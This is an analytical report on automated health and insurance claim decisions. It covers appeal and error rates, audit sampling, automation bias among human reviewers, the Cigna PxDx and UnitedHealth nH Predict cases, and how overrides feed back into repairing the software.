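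The Medicare Advantage overturn rates of 81% for 2024 and 67% for 2025 aren't directly comparable. The 2025 figure covers only standard, non-urgent requests to six insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer's rate by enrollment. Insurers must publish percentages but not counts, so nobody can calculate a rate from the pooled appeals. The two methods can give very different results. If two insurers have the same number of members, and one overturns 90% of 900 appeals while the other overturns 40% of 100, together they overturn 85% of appeals, but the average weighted by enrollment is 65%. Kaiser Permanente probably lowers the published average in the same way. It overturned only 40% of appeals in 2025, and its members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024.

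A reversal is also not strong evidence that the denial was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a required document, in which case the denial was correct given what the insurer had. Insurers decide the first level of appeal themselves, and their incentives differ by program. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, unlike in the other two programs. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has suggested that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their own denials more carefully and may explain their higher reversal rate.

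Reversal rates vary just as much by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that in June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests to move patients into skilled nursing facilities. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. The reversal rate was 97% for naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of the requests. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from the trade publication Becker's. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth have treated this kind of reversal rate as an error rate, alleging that naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, is wrong 90% of the time.

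HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the same 19 insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. The reversal rates are consistent with better-founded denials, but also with insurers fighting these appeals harder because the stays cost more. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that Medicare pays an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital and $16,000 for one in a skilled nursing facility.

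An overturn rate as high as 95% makes it hard to believe the initial reviews were sound, and HHS OIG concludes that insurers at first denied some patients care they needed. But if the 82% of skilled nursing denials that were not appealed were all correct, only 17% of all the denials were wrong. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, though some people with strong cases are less able to appeal.

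### A federal review of randomly chosen denials

Checking a random sample of denials avoids this problem. HHS OIG did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) for 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80% of the program's members. It randomly drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from the roughly 283,000 denials the insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Removing cases that weren't real denials, such as exact duplicates, left 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials.

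Coding experts compared each file with Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians judged whether the care was medically necessary when that was in question. One physician could rule a service unnecessary, but three had to agree that it was necessary. This rule favored the insurers, so the results may understate the error rate.

| Type of denial | Request met the rules (95% interval) | Met the rules and reversed within three months (95% interval) |
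|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 13.3% (8.9–19.3%) | 2.8% (1.4–5.7%) |
| Payment | 18.1% (11.7–26.8%) | 6.3% (3.0–12.9%) |

Three months later, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongly denied authorizations, although every appeal of a wrong denial in the sample succeeded.

The sample also shows how far off an estimate based on appeals can be. An earlier HHS OIG report had put the reversal rate at about 75% for 2014 to 2016, more than five times the 13% that the sample found. Counting successful appeals as a share of all denials errs in the other direction. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 86,000 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials on appeal, or 6%, and about 259,000 of 56.2 million payment denials, or 0.5%. (The gap for payments may be partly a matter of labels, because providers under contract with the insurer file disputes, which are not formally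 appeals.)

The intervals are wide partly because HHS OIG sampled relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials, to avoid overburdening them with record requests, and gave each of those files more weight. The insurer with the most payment denials contributed only 31 eligible files, each representing about 2,150 denials. One more wrong denial among those 31 would have raised the overall estimate by 1.3 percentage points.

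AHIP objected that the report gave a misleading impression, since insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) adds that the investigators had faulted just 33 of the 247 denials. These numbers are consistent with the report, because 33 of 247 is 13%. AHIP's 95% is a share of all requests, while the 13% is a share of denials. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about 0.7% of all requests. The 0.7% is the relevant figure for a patient about to request treatment, and the 13% for one who has already been denied. HHS OIG projected from the sampled week that the 15 insurers wrongly deny about 85,000 authorizations a year.

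A stronger objection is that some of these denials may not have been wrong under the rules at the time. Insurers based many of them on their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, which weren't in Medicare's rules. Federal guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to tell whether the agency that runs Medicare would have allowed every such denial. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's criteria where they exist, so the 13% figure may be out of date. It also combines decisions by people and software, so it doesn't show how often automation alone gets decisions wrong.

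The payment denials are more informative about software. Most of the wrong ones in the sample came from manual review mistakes or programming errors. In one case, an insurer's system was supposed to send claims from providers with several tax numbers to a person but did not. It picked the wrong number for a physical therapist, treated the therapist as out of network and denied a $108 claim, an amount few providers would have bothered to dispute. The insurer discovered the fault only when the investigators asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

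Sampled reviews like this one are rare. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, audits some Medicare Advantage insurers each year and examines a sample of their denials, but according to HHS OIG it doesn't calculate the rate of inappropriate denials. HHS OIG also recommended that CMS consider focusing its audits on services with a history of wrong denials. Targeted audits would find more errors per file, but they would reintroduce selective labels, so their error rate wouldn't apply to denials in general. For example, the audited claims that Kumar and colleagues studied needed rework far more often than randomly drawn claims usually do.

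### Auditing claims at random

An insurer can use a random audit, in which people fully review a random sample of claims, to estimate the error rate among claims its software settles alone. Suppose the software settles 8,000 claims in a month and auditors find 12 errors in a sample of 400. The estimated error rate is 12 ÷ 400, or 3%, which would mean about 240 errors in the month.

Chance could have put more or fewer errors into the sample. A 95% interval collects the true rates *p* that lie close enough to the observed 3%, and its ends solve

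(0.03 − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 400

The solutions, about 1.7% and 5.2%, are the ends of the interval, which corresponds to roughly 140 to 410 errors among the 8,000 claims. If the true rate were 2%, as for the easy claims in the earlier example, a sample with 12 errors would be somewhat unlucky, but the interval would still include 2%.

At $40 a review, the audit of 400 claims costs $16,000. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reviews, which raises the cost to about $64,000. The width depends much more on the number of claims in the sample than on the share of all automated claims they make up, so an insurer with 80,000 automated claims would get nearly the same interval from 400 audits.

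A simple random sample works badly for rare decisions. If 400 of the 8,000 settled claims were denials, a sample of 400 would include only about 20 of them, too few to estimate the rate of wrong denials reliably. The insurer can instead audit 200 approvals and 200 denials and weight the results, as HHS OIG did. Suppose the auditors find two errors among the approvals (1%) and 30 among the denials (15%). Applied to all the settled claims, those rates give 76 wrong approvals out of 7,600 and 60 wrong denials out of 400, a combined error rate of 1.7%. Without the weights, the 32 errors in 400 files would give a misleading rate of 8%.

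Auditors also make mistakes, so the identity applies to them as well as to the original reviewers. If auditors caught 90% of errors and wrongly faulted 1% of correct decisions, a reported error rate of 3% would correspond to a true rate of (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%. Like adjusters, auditors test the software better if they decide each claim before seeing the software's answer. Having a second auditor review some of the files would show how often two careful people disagree.

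Random audits of claims that people reviewed can supply the missing terms of the identity. Suppose auditors examine the software's original proposals on 400 such claims and judge 20 of them wrong. The reviewers had changed 12 of those 20 and 4 of the 380 correct ones. The error rate is then 5%, the detection rate 60% and *f* about 1%, which together give the 4% override rate the insurer already knew. The detection rate is the least certain because it rests on only 20 wrong proposals, and its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Narrowing that interval to ten points either way would take about 90 wrong proposals, which at a 5% error rate would mean auditing about 1,800 claims.

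## When human reviewers approve what the system proposes

A reviewer's ability to catch wrong proposals depends heavily on her working conditions. An adjuster who catches most of them with 20 minutes per file will catch almost none with ten seconds. To act as a real check, she needs time to read the file, access to the original evidence as well as the software's summary, and enough competence to judge both. She must also have the authority to change the proposal and be able to use it without risking her pay or job.

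A shortage of any one of these limits the value of the rest. Suppose a reviewer opens half the files, spots 80% of the errors in them, and corrects three-quarters of the errors she spots because she is behind schedule. She then corrects 30% of all errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75). Training her to spot 90% of errors would raise that to only about 34%, while opening every file would double it to 60%.

### Batches and quotas

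Batch approval deprives reviewers of both time and evidence. Knight describes large health plans where software may queue thousands of recommendations a day for review, each with a confidence score and a suggested action. A reviewer who clears 2,000 of them in a seven-hour day has less than 13 seconds for each, too little to read a medical record. The reviewer's expertise then hardly matters, because a heart specialist and a trainee who both approve the list without opening it will get identical results.

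Quotas can penalize overrides even if nobody intends them to. Suppose an adjuster has to finish 100 claims in a seven-hour day. Approving a proposal takes her three minutes. Overriding one takes 15, because she has to find the right clause, recalculate the payment and write a reason. Approving all 100 would take 300 of her 420 minutes, and each override adds 12, so she can make at most ten overrides and still meet the quota. If 15 proposals are wrong, she has to approve five of them anyway or miss the quota.

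### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not judge a claim independently if she sees the software's answer first, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes this bias as following a tool despite available information that contradicts it, because the user has not noticed or considered that information.

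It produces two types of mistake. An adjuster makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, for instance by paying for a staged collision that had a low fraud score. She makes a commission error if she acts on a wrong recommendation, for instance by denying the kitchen claim as a slow leak when the file contains a plumber's report of a burst hose.

In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people overrelied on software more often when tasks were complex or time was short, and less often when they had to answer to others for their decisions. Claims reviewers are at risk because quotas keep them short of time and they rarely have to answer for a wrong denial if the claimant never appeals.

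After seeing a tool make mistakes, some users err in the opposite direction and ignore it even when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An adjuster who has watched the software misread three invoices may start changing correct amounts too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most of the evidence for automation bias comes from diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where a person could in principle establish the answer. Most of the evidence for aversion comes from tasks that involve predicting what people will do. Deciding whether a policy covers a burst pipe is closer to diagnosis, so automation bias is probably the greater danger in claims.

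### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, adopted a system called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) more than a decade ago. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how it worked, using internal records and interviews with former employees. Cigna staff listed the tests and procedures they considered acceptable for each illness. Software compared the codes on a bill with the list and denied payment if they didn't match. The claim then went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed denials in batches without opening the files. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 denials took ten seconds.

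According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. They could have reviewed only a small share of the requests carefully. If a careful review takes two minutes, 100 hours is enough for 3,000 reviews, or 1% of the denials, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. At one minute each, those denials would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

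Former executives said Cigna wanted to avoid ordinary reviews because a denial that passed through a nurse and a physician could cost a few hundred dollars to process, which made it cheaper to pay small claims without question. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated in a company presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna would have lost money on the change if a physician's review had cost $150, so the savings seem to have depended on the doctors not reviewing the claims. Cigna also tracked how many PxDx cases each medical director handled and sent the directors monthly scorecards.

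The reporters give no error rate for the denials, and they could not determine what share of the claims that went through the system were denied. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, said it let the company cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny. Denials made in 1.2 seconds could be correct if the list was accurate, but if it wasn't, thousands could be wrong without any doctor noticing. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would have revealed few of the list's mistakes.

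The reporters followed one denial through the appeals process. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it as not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. More time and evidence would not have been enough to prevent an unreasonable denial in this case, because the second doctor cited van Terheyden's records and so apparently had the evidence that the first never opened.

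Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and declined to give further details. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care, though a patient could still be left with the bill.

The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have sued the company in federal court in California. They allege that PxDx violates a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Their complaint also gives an average processing time of 1.2 seconds, but this is the same number the reporters published and should not count as a second measurement.

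### nH Predict and the Lokken case

The PxDx reviewers reportedly lacked time and evidence. The dispute over nH Predict, a tool used by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, is mainly about whether staff who knew their patients well could safely disagree with its output.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists what the tool estimates for patients who leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility: how long they will stay, how much function they will regain, how intensive their therapy will be, their risk of returning to hospital, where similar patients went afterwards and how much help those patients needed there. According to the plaintiffs, the tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

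By UnitedHealth's account, naviHealth follows design D. It employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physician medical directors, who decide each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023. They still use it to plan discharges and to help choose when they review whether a stay should continue.

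Eight patients or their representatives give a very different account in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians, set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. They cite an investigation by the health news site STAT for the target. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth first set the target at 3% and later narrowed it to 1%. STAT also reported that physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. The reporters' award entry, *Denied by AI*, published by the Online News Association, describes the 1% as an overall target and adds that employees faced dismissal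 if they did not stay close to the predictions.

On a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. For a coordinator with 50 such patients, the predicted stays would total 830 days, and the target would allow a difference of 8.3 days. Two patients who each needed five extra days would put her over that limit unless others left early. She would therefore have a strong reason to agree with the software, even if she had years of experience and daily contact with her patients.

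In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about the target and the discipline. The denial is general, while the reporting on both is detailed.

The prediction could affect denials through the review dates even if no physician looked at it. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, a patient with three reviews during her stay would face a risk of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A tool that recommends no denials would still produce more wrong ones if it predicted short stays and so brought reviews forward.

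The review dates also complicate the best-known cases. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT* describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that the same insurer moved to end coverage for Ken Drost, 87, after 16 days, the number naviHealth had predicted. Drost stayed another week at a cost of $2,624 and lost two appeals before the insurer agreed to pay, just before the third hearing. If coordinators schedule reviews near the predicted discharge date, many denials will fall around then even when physicians judge independently. The match between prediction and denial is suspicious, but it does not prove that anyone deferred to the tool.

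The plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is less well supported. It appears to rest on their allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal or by an administrative law judge. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not claim to know first-hand. UnitedHealth Group denies the figure and says it seems to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even an accurate reversal rate would not establish the error rate, because it covers only denials that were appealed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they cite KFF's figures for marketplace plans, where appeals are far rarer than in Medicare Advantage.

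No court has decided whether UnitedHealth used the tool to deny care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The main question left is whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company can cite a physician's involvement in every denial, and the plaintiffs have to show that the physicians did not actually make the decisions.

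That makes the working conditions of naviHealth's staff important evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. The company must also produce documents about how nH Predict works and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, but not the source code or the data. According to a Senate report cited in the order, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because it began using the contractor and the tool together, the increase does not show how much the tool contributed.

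The case was still in its evidence-gathering stage in the autumn of 2026. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members (class certification) and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may be postponed, because at a hearing on September 1 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to October 14 and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule.

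### A hotline where staff overrode wrong scores

People sometimes catch a system's errors even when disagreeing takes extra effort. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's estimated risk of later removal from home scored 18 or higher, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

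A technical fault then gave the model wrong inputs, including zeros where a family had a record, so some scores shown to staff were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made up to December 2017. Their analysis covers 11,802 calls in which staff had discretion.

The staff used the scores. Among cases that the corrected model put in the mandatory group, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. They also noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often right, because more than half of the underscored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

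Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and slightly under 34% of the correct ones. In the override identity, these are the detection rate and the rate of changing correct output, and the first was only modestly higher. This comparison is a little harsh, because the county expected staff to weigh more than the score, and closing a correctly labeled case could be the right decision.

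De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland judges, who were more likely to follow recommended sentences for violent offenses when errors made them too short, and tended to discount them when errors made them too long. Claims reviewers could similarly miss errors in one direction more often than in the other. An insurer that measured a single detection rate for all errors might not notice that its staff caught most overpayments but few wrong denials.

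The hotline study has other limits. Most of the scoring errors were small, and a "correct" score is the one the model would have calculated with the right inputs, which isn't necessarily the child's true risk. The researchers could only observe past decisions, so they couldn't test which features of the job helped staff catch mistakes. They did suggest some, all of which claims reviewers may lack.

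Independent evidence probably mattered most. Hotline staff had the details of the call and could look up the family's history in the county's own records, which still correctly showed the information missing from the score. A Cigna doctor who signed a batch without opening it had nothing to compare with the software's answer. The hotline staff also had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New employees who have always worked from a system's proposals may never acquire that skill. An insurer could therefore catch a smaller share of the system's errors as experienced adjusters retire, even if nothing else changes.

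The county's tool also displayed only a number, with no reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. Claims software built on language models often drafts a full explanation, which could discourage checking even more, because a nurse who reads a fluent summary of a patient's progress may feel that she has already read the file.

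### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

An insurer can test how often its reviewers catch wrong proposals. The main difficulty is that wrong proposals are scarce, so an ordinary audit has to examine many claims to find enough of them. One solution is for staff to take closed claims whose correct answers are well established, attach a wrong proposal to each and put them in the normal queue. If reviewers correct 60 out of 100 planted errors, the detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 69%.

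The insurer can then estimate how many real errors got through. If the same reviewers correctly fixed 240 real errors that month, the total was about 240 ÷ 0.6, or 400, and they missed about 160. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose half of the planted errors were misread amounts, of which reviewers caught 90%, and half were misapplied exclusions, of which they caught 30%, for an overall rate of 60%. If exclusions make up 80% of real errors and misread amounts the other 20%, the true detection rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%, or 42%. The total is then about 571, and reviewers missed about 331.

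Skilled staff have to spend time preparing planted errors, and the insurer has to make sure none of them triggers a real letter or payment. The test also misses any type of error its designers haven't thought of. Reviewers who suspect a test may work more carefully until it ends, so a few planted errors every week will give a more accurate result than a hundred in one announced month.

Blind second review uses real errors, so there is no doubt about whether they are typical. A second reviewer decides a random sample of claims without seeing the software's proposal or the first reviewer's decision, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. For 400 claims, this takes as much work as a random audit of the same size, plus the senior colleague's time.

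Most of the disagreements may have nothing to do with the software. If it is wrong on 5% of claims and the first reviewers catch 60% of those errors, they miss errors in 2% of the sample, or eight of 400 claims. If two careful adjusters would also disagree on 9% of claims because the claims are difficult, that adds up to 36 more disagreements. The result then depends heavily on the senior colleague's judgment. Blind review also misses errors that both reviewers make, for instance because the same training course taught them to misread a clause.

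Neither test measures how much seeing the proposal influences reviewers. To estimate that, the insurer can have reviewers decide some claims before they see the proposal. Suppose the software proposes to deny 1,000 claims, and the insurer splits them at random into two groups of 500. In one group, reviewers see the proposal from the start and deny 96% of the claims. In the other, they record their own decision first and deny 88%. The difference of eight percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 11, estimates the effect of seeing the proposal first. On 500 claims, that is about 40 people denied because of this effect.

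The experiment doesn't show which group was right, so an auditor would still have to check some of the claims. It also gives up part of the time the software saves. If a proposal cuts the average review from 20 minutes to eight, deciding 500 claims without proposals takes an extra 100 hours. Under design D, the software still has some influence when the insurer hides the proposal, because nurses receive only the requests it did not approve.

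Time logs are the easiest check to run, because most claims systems already record when someone opens and closes a file. They can show that a reviewer had too little time to assess a claim, but not that a longer review was good. The insurer times a few careful reviews of each type of claim, uses them to set a minimum, and counts the decisions that fall below it. This check doesn't catch reviewers who read everything and still defer to the software. It also becomes less useful if reviewers are required to meet the minimum. If the insurer demands at least two minutes per claim, some will open several files at once and let the clock run.

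## How overrides are used to change the system

An override corrects one claim, but the software will repeat the mistake on the next similar claim unless somebody changes its rules, its instructions or the information it receives. A change based on a handful of overrides can easily cause errors on claims the software used to decide correctly, and the insurer may not notice because reviewers see only some of the claims.

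### From overrides to a repair

In an earlier example, software cited a slow-leak exclusion in 400 proposed denials. Adjusters rewrote the explanation in 80 cases and paid the claim in 12. To learn from these 92 overrides, the insurer first collects them and the 308 proposals that adjusters left unchanged. It needs both because 12 payments out of 400 proposals may point to a minor fault, while 12 out of 15 would mean that the software nearly always misapplies the exclusion.

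Next, the insurer groups the overrides by cause. It can first sort them by policy clause and claim type, but somebody still has to read the files, because overrides involving the same clause can have different causes. Suppose that in six of the 12 payments, a plumber's report arrived after the software made its proposal. In four, the software treated an old stain as proof of a slow leak, and in two, the adjuster forgot that the policy excludes leaks lasting 14 days or more.

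Only the four stain cases call for a change in how the software judges leaks. For the late reports, the insurer could have the software request a plumber's report before it proposes a denial. The software was right in the last two cases, so training it on those overrides would teach it the adjuster's mistake. A blind second review can help tell these kinds of cases apart, though some claims have no clear answer.

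The 80 rewritten explanations need different fixes. If 60 of the originals left out the 14-day limit, the insurer can add it to the letter template. If the other 20 quoted an old policy, the fault is in the search that retrieves policy text.

| Cause of the overrides | Repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing or wrong | Change the rule | The new rule also affects claims nobody had in mind |
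| The decision is right but the explanation is poor | Change the prompt or letter template | New wording in a prompt can alter decisions too |
| The software reads old or missing policy text | Change how it retrieves the text | The newest wording may be wrong for an older loss |
| Errors cluster at low confidence or high value | Change the threshold for human review | Reviewers get more work, and the software still makes the errors |
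| Errors are common but nobody can describe the cause | Retrain the model on corrected claims | Any decision may change, and the model learns reviewers' mistakes |

Refining and substituting overrides also need different tests. A repair to an explanation should not change any decisions, so the insurer can compare decisions before and after the repair and have someone read the new letters. A repair prompted by substituting overrides should change some decisions, so the insurer needs to test it on claims with known correct answers, including many whose decisions should stay the same. Confusing the two types of override leads to bad repairs. If the insurer took the 80 rewrites as a sign of wrong denials, it might loosen an exclusion that the software applied correctly. If it took the 12 payments as a wording problem, it would improve the letters but continue to issue wrong denials.

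Retraining also requires deciding how far back the data should go. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on health claims, a model trained on the 12,000 most recent audited claims was more often right about the claims it ranked as most suspicious than one trained on all 90,000 earlier ones, but it found fewer of the errors overall. They suggest that older claims add noise but cover more kinds of error.

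### A vendor's account of 18 groups of overrides

Soroco's *How a Leading Insurer Increased Straight-Through Claim Processing by 32%* describes an insurer that used the company's software to connect the records of its AI agents with the actions of its adjusters. Soroco doesn't name the insurer, and no outsider appears to have audited the figures. People had to step in on 41% of the claims the software observed. Eighteen groups of overrides, defined by combinations of factors such as claim type, customer type and claim value, accounted for over 60% of repeated manual decisions. After the insurer revised prompts, limits and decision logic, straight-through processing reportedly rose by 32% and manual work fell by 28%.

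A few causes could plausibly explain most repeated overrides. The results are much harder to assess because Soroco gives no starting rate, period, number of claims or error rate. The 32% could be a relative increase or a rise of 32 percentage points. If both results are relative changes in the number of claims, the autonomy rate would have risen from about 47% to 62%. However, 41% of claims needed a person, which implies a starting rate of 59%. The mismatch may arise because the company measured manual work in hours.

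The missing error rate matters most, because an insurer can raise straight-through processing by letting the software make decisions that adjusters used to correct. Soroco also treats human corrections as the right answers when it tests changes. It reports that many fraud overrides involved trusted providers and repeat customers, about whom adjusters knew things the software agents didn't. The adjusters may well have been right, but a test that assumes so can't show whether they were too trusting.

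### Rules learned from parcel auditors

*Trace2Policy* (2026), by Zha, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company SF Express, gives a fuller account of a correction cycle, though in logistics rather than insurance. Their system supports auditors at a large logistics carrier who rule on disputes over liability for damaged parcels. An auditor approves or rejects each dispute and assigns it a reason category.

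A language model wrote the first rules from 476 records of how two expert auditors worked. Over eight rounds, the team ran the rules on 10 to 20 new cases at a time and compared the results with the auditors' decisions. They sorted the errors by whether a rule was missing, wrong or in conflict with another, grouped them by root cause and wrote one fix for each cause.

Accuracy in approving or rejecting disputes was 90%, 85%, 80% and 90% in the first four rounds, then fell to 70% in round 5. The team traced the fall to a rule they had added in round 3, which rejected disputes carrying a code for shared liability. The rule fitted the errors they had seen, but the screen showed the current code, not the original, and an auditor might have just assigned it while handling the dispute. The team told the system to use the words describing the reviewer's action instead. Accuracy returned to 90% in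 round 6 and was 80% and 100% in the last two rounds.

These percentages rest on very few cases. Round 5 had six errors at 70% accuracy, which implies 20 cases and a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. Small batches may also explain why the bad rule got through round 4 unnoticed. If 5% of cases have some feature, a batch of 15 has a 46% chance of containing none of them. The repair also may not work in insurance, because it relies on what a human reviewer has already written in the file, and claims software often wouldn't have that when it makes a proposal.

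The refined rules raised accuracy on the cases used to refine them, but not on new ones. Across five language models, average accuracy on the 111 refinement cases rose from 69% with the first rules to 79% with the refined rules. On 40 cases set aside for testing, the refined rules scored 75.1% and the first rules 76.4%. On a larger set of 139, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.2% with the refined rules and 82.7% with no rules, while approving every dispute would have scored 77.0%. Accuracy alone understates the benefit of the refined rules, because with them Opus found 90% of the disputes it should have rejected, compared with 56% without, though it also wrongly rejected more.

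The carrier deployed the rules as ordinary program code. On 1,462 cases collected before the 22-day deployment, the final version was 77.3% accurate, compared with 76.6% for approving everything. This small lead may be overstated, because auditors saw the system's answer before giving their own and may have been drawn towards it. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat for anyone who uses such decisions to measure accuracy. They also attribute about 40% of the remaining errors under the refined rules to cases where the correct answer was unclear, which no rule change would fix.

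### Testing a repair

Zha and colleagues' experience is still a strong reason to test every change. A practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without checking it against past cases. Average accuracy fell from 78.9% to 66.8% on the refinement cases and from 75.1% to 67.5% on the 40 cases set aside.

A test that measures only average accuracy can miss a large drop on one type of case. Zha and colleagues also tried their method on legal questions about hearsay (roughly, statements from outside court that a party offers as proof of what they say). The first round of changes raised the average accuracy of three models from 83.9% to 84.9%. But on statements offered for some other purpose, which don't count as hearsay, accuracy fell by 36 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. A second round corrected this and brought the average to 92.2%. The team had used errors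 from the test questions to write the first round of changes, so the final score isn't an independent test of the method. An insurer would have the same problem if it tested a repair on the claims that prompted it.

The test also has to cover the reasons for a decision. In an automated version of the method, the software reran the previous 15 cases after each round and undid the changes if accuracy on approving or rejecting fell by more than 2%. With only 15 cases, one extra error lowers accuracy by almost 7%, enough to undo a whole round. Without the check, decisions were about as accurate, and accuracy on reason categories rose from about 46% to 50%. The check had probably discarded repairs that improved the reasons, which are the repairs that refining overrides call for. The paper reports the version without the check as the deployed one, but elsewhere describes the check as always on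 during refinement.

### One-sided feedback

Reviewers can override only the decisions they see, so a system that stops flagging a certain kind of claim gets no more corrections on it. If a fraud model flags 500 claims a month and investigators find that 300 are legitimate, an engineer might make the model flag fewer claims. False alarms would then fall, but the insurer would pay any fraudulent claims that the model now missed, and no one would override those payments.

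The direction of this bias depends on the workflow. If software denies some claims by rule and people review only proposed payments, overrides will reveal excessive payments but almost never incorrect denials. Changes based on these overrides will then tend to make the system stricter.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) measures the effect in a simulation of credit checks. Software flags or clears alerts about company owners, and analysts review every flagged alert but only 5% of the cleared ones. Partway through, the rules change and the software starts to flag too many people. A search program then proposes edits to correct it. All the data are synthetic, and neither the software nor the search program is a language model.

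In one run, the new rule counted ownership through chains of companies, so someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of another has a 20% stake in the second. The program first proposed an unrelated edit that would have removed one type of name match, a "formal designation", as a reason to flag anyone.

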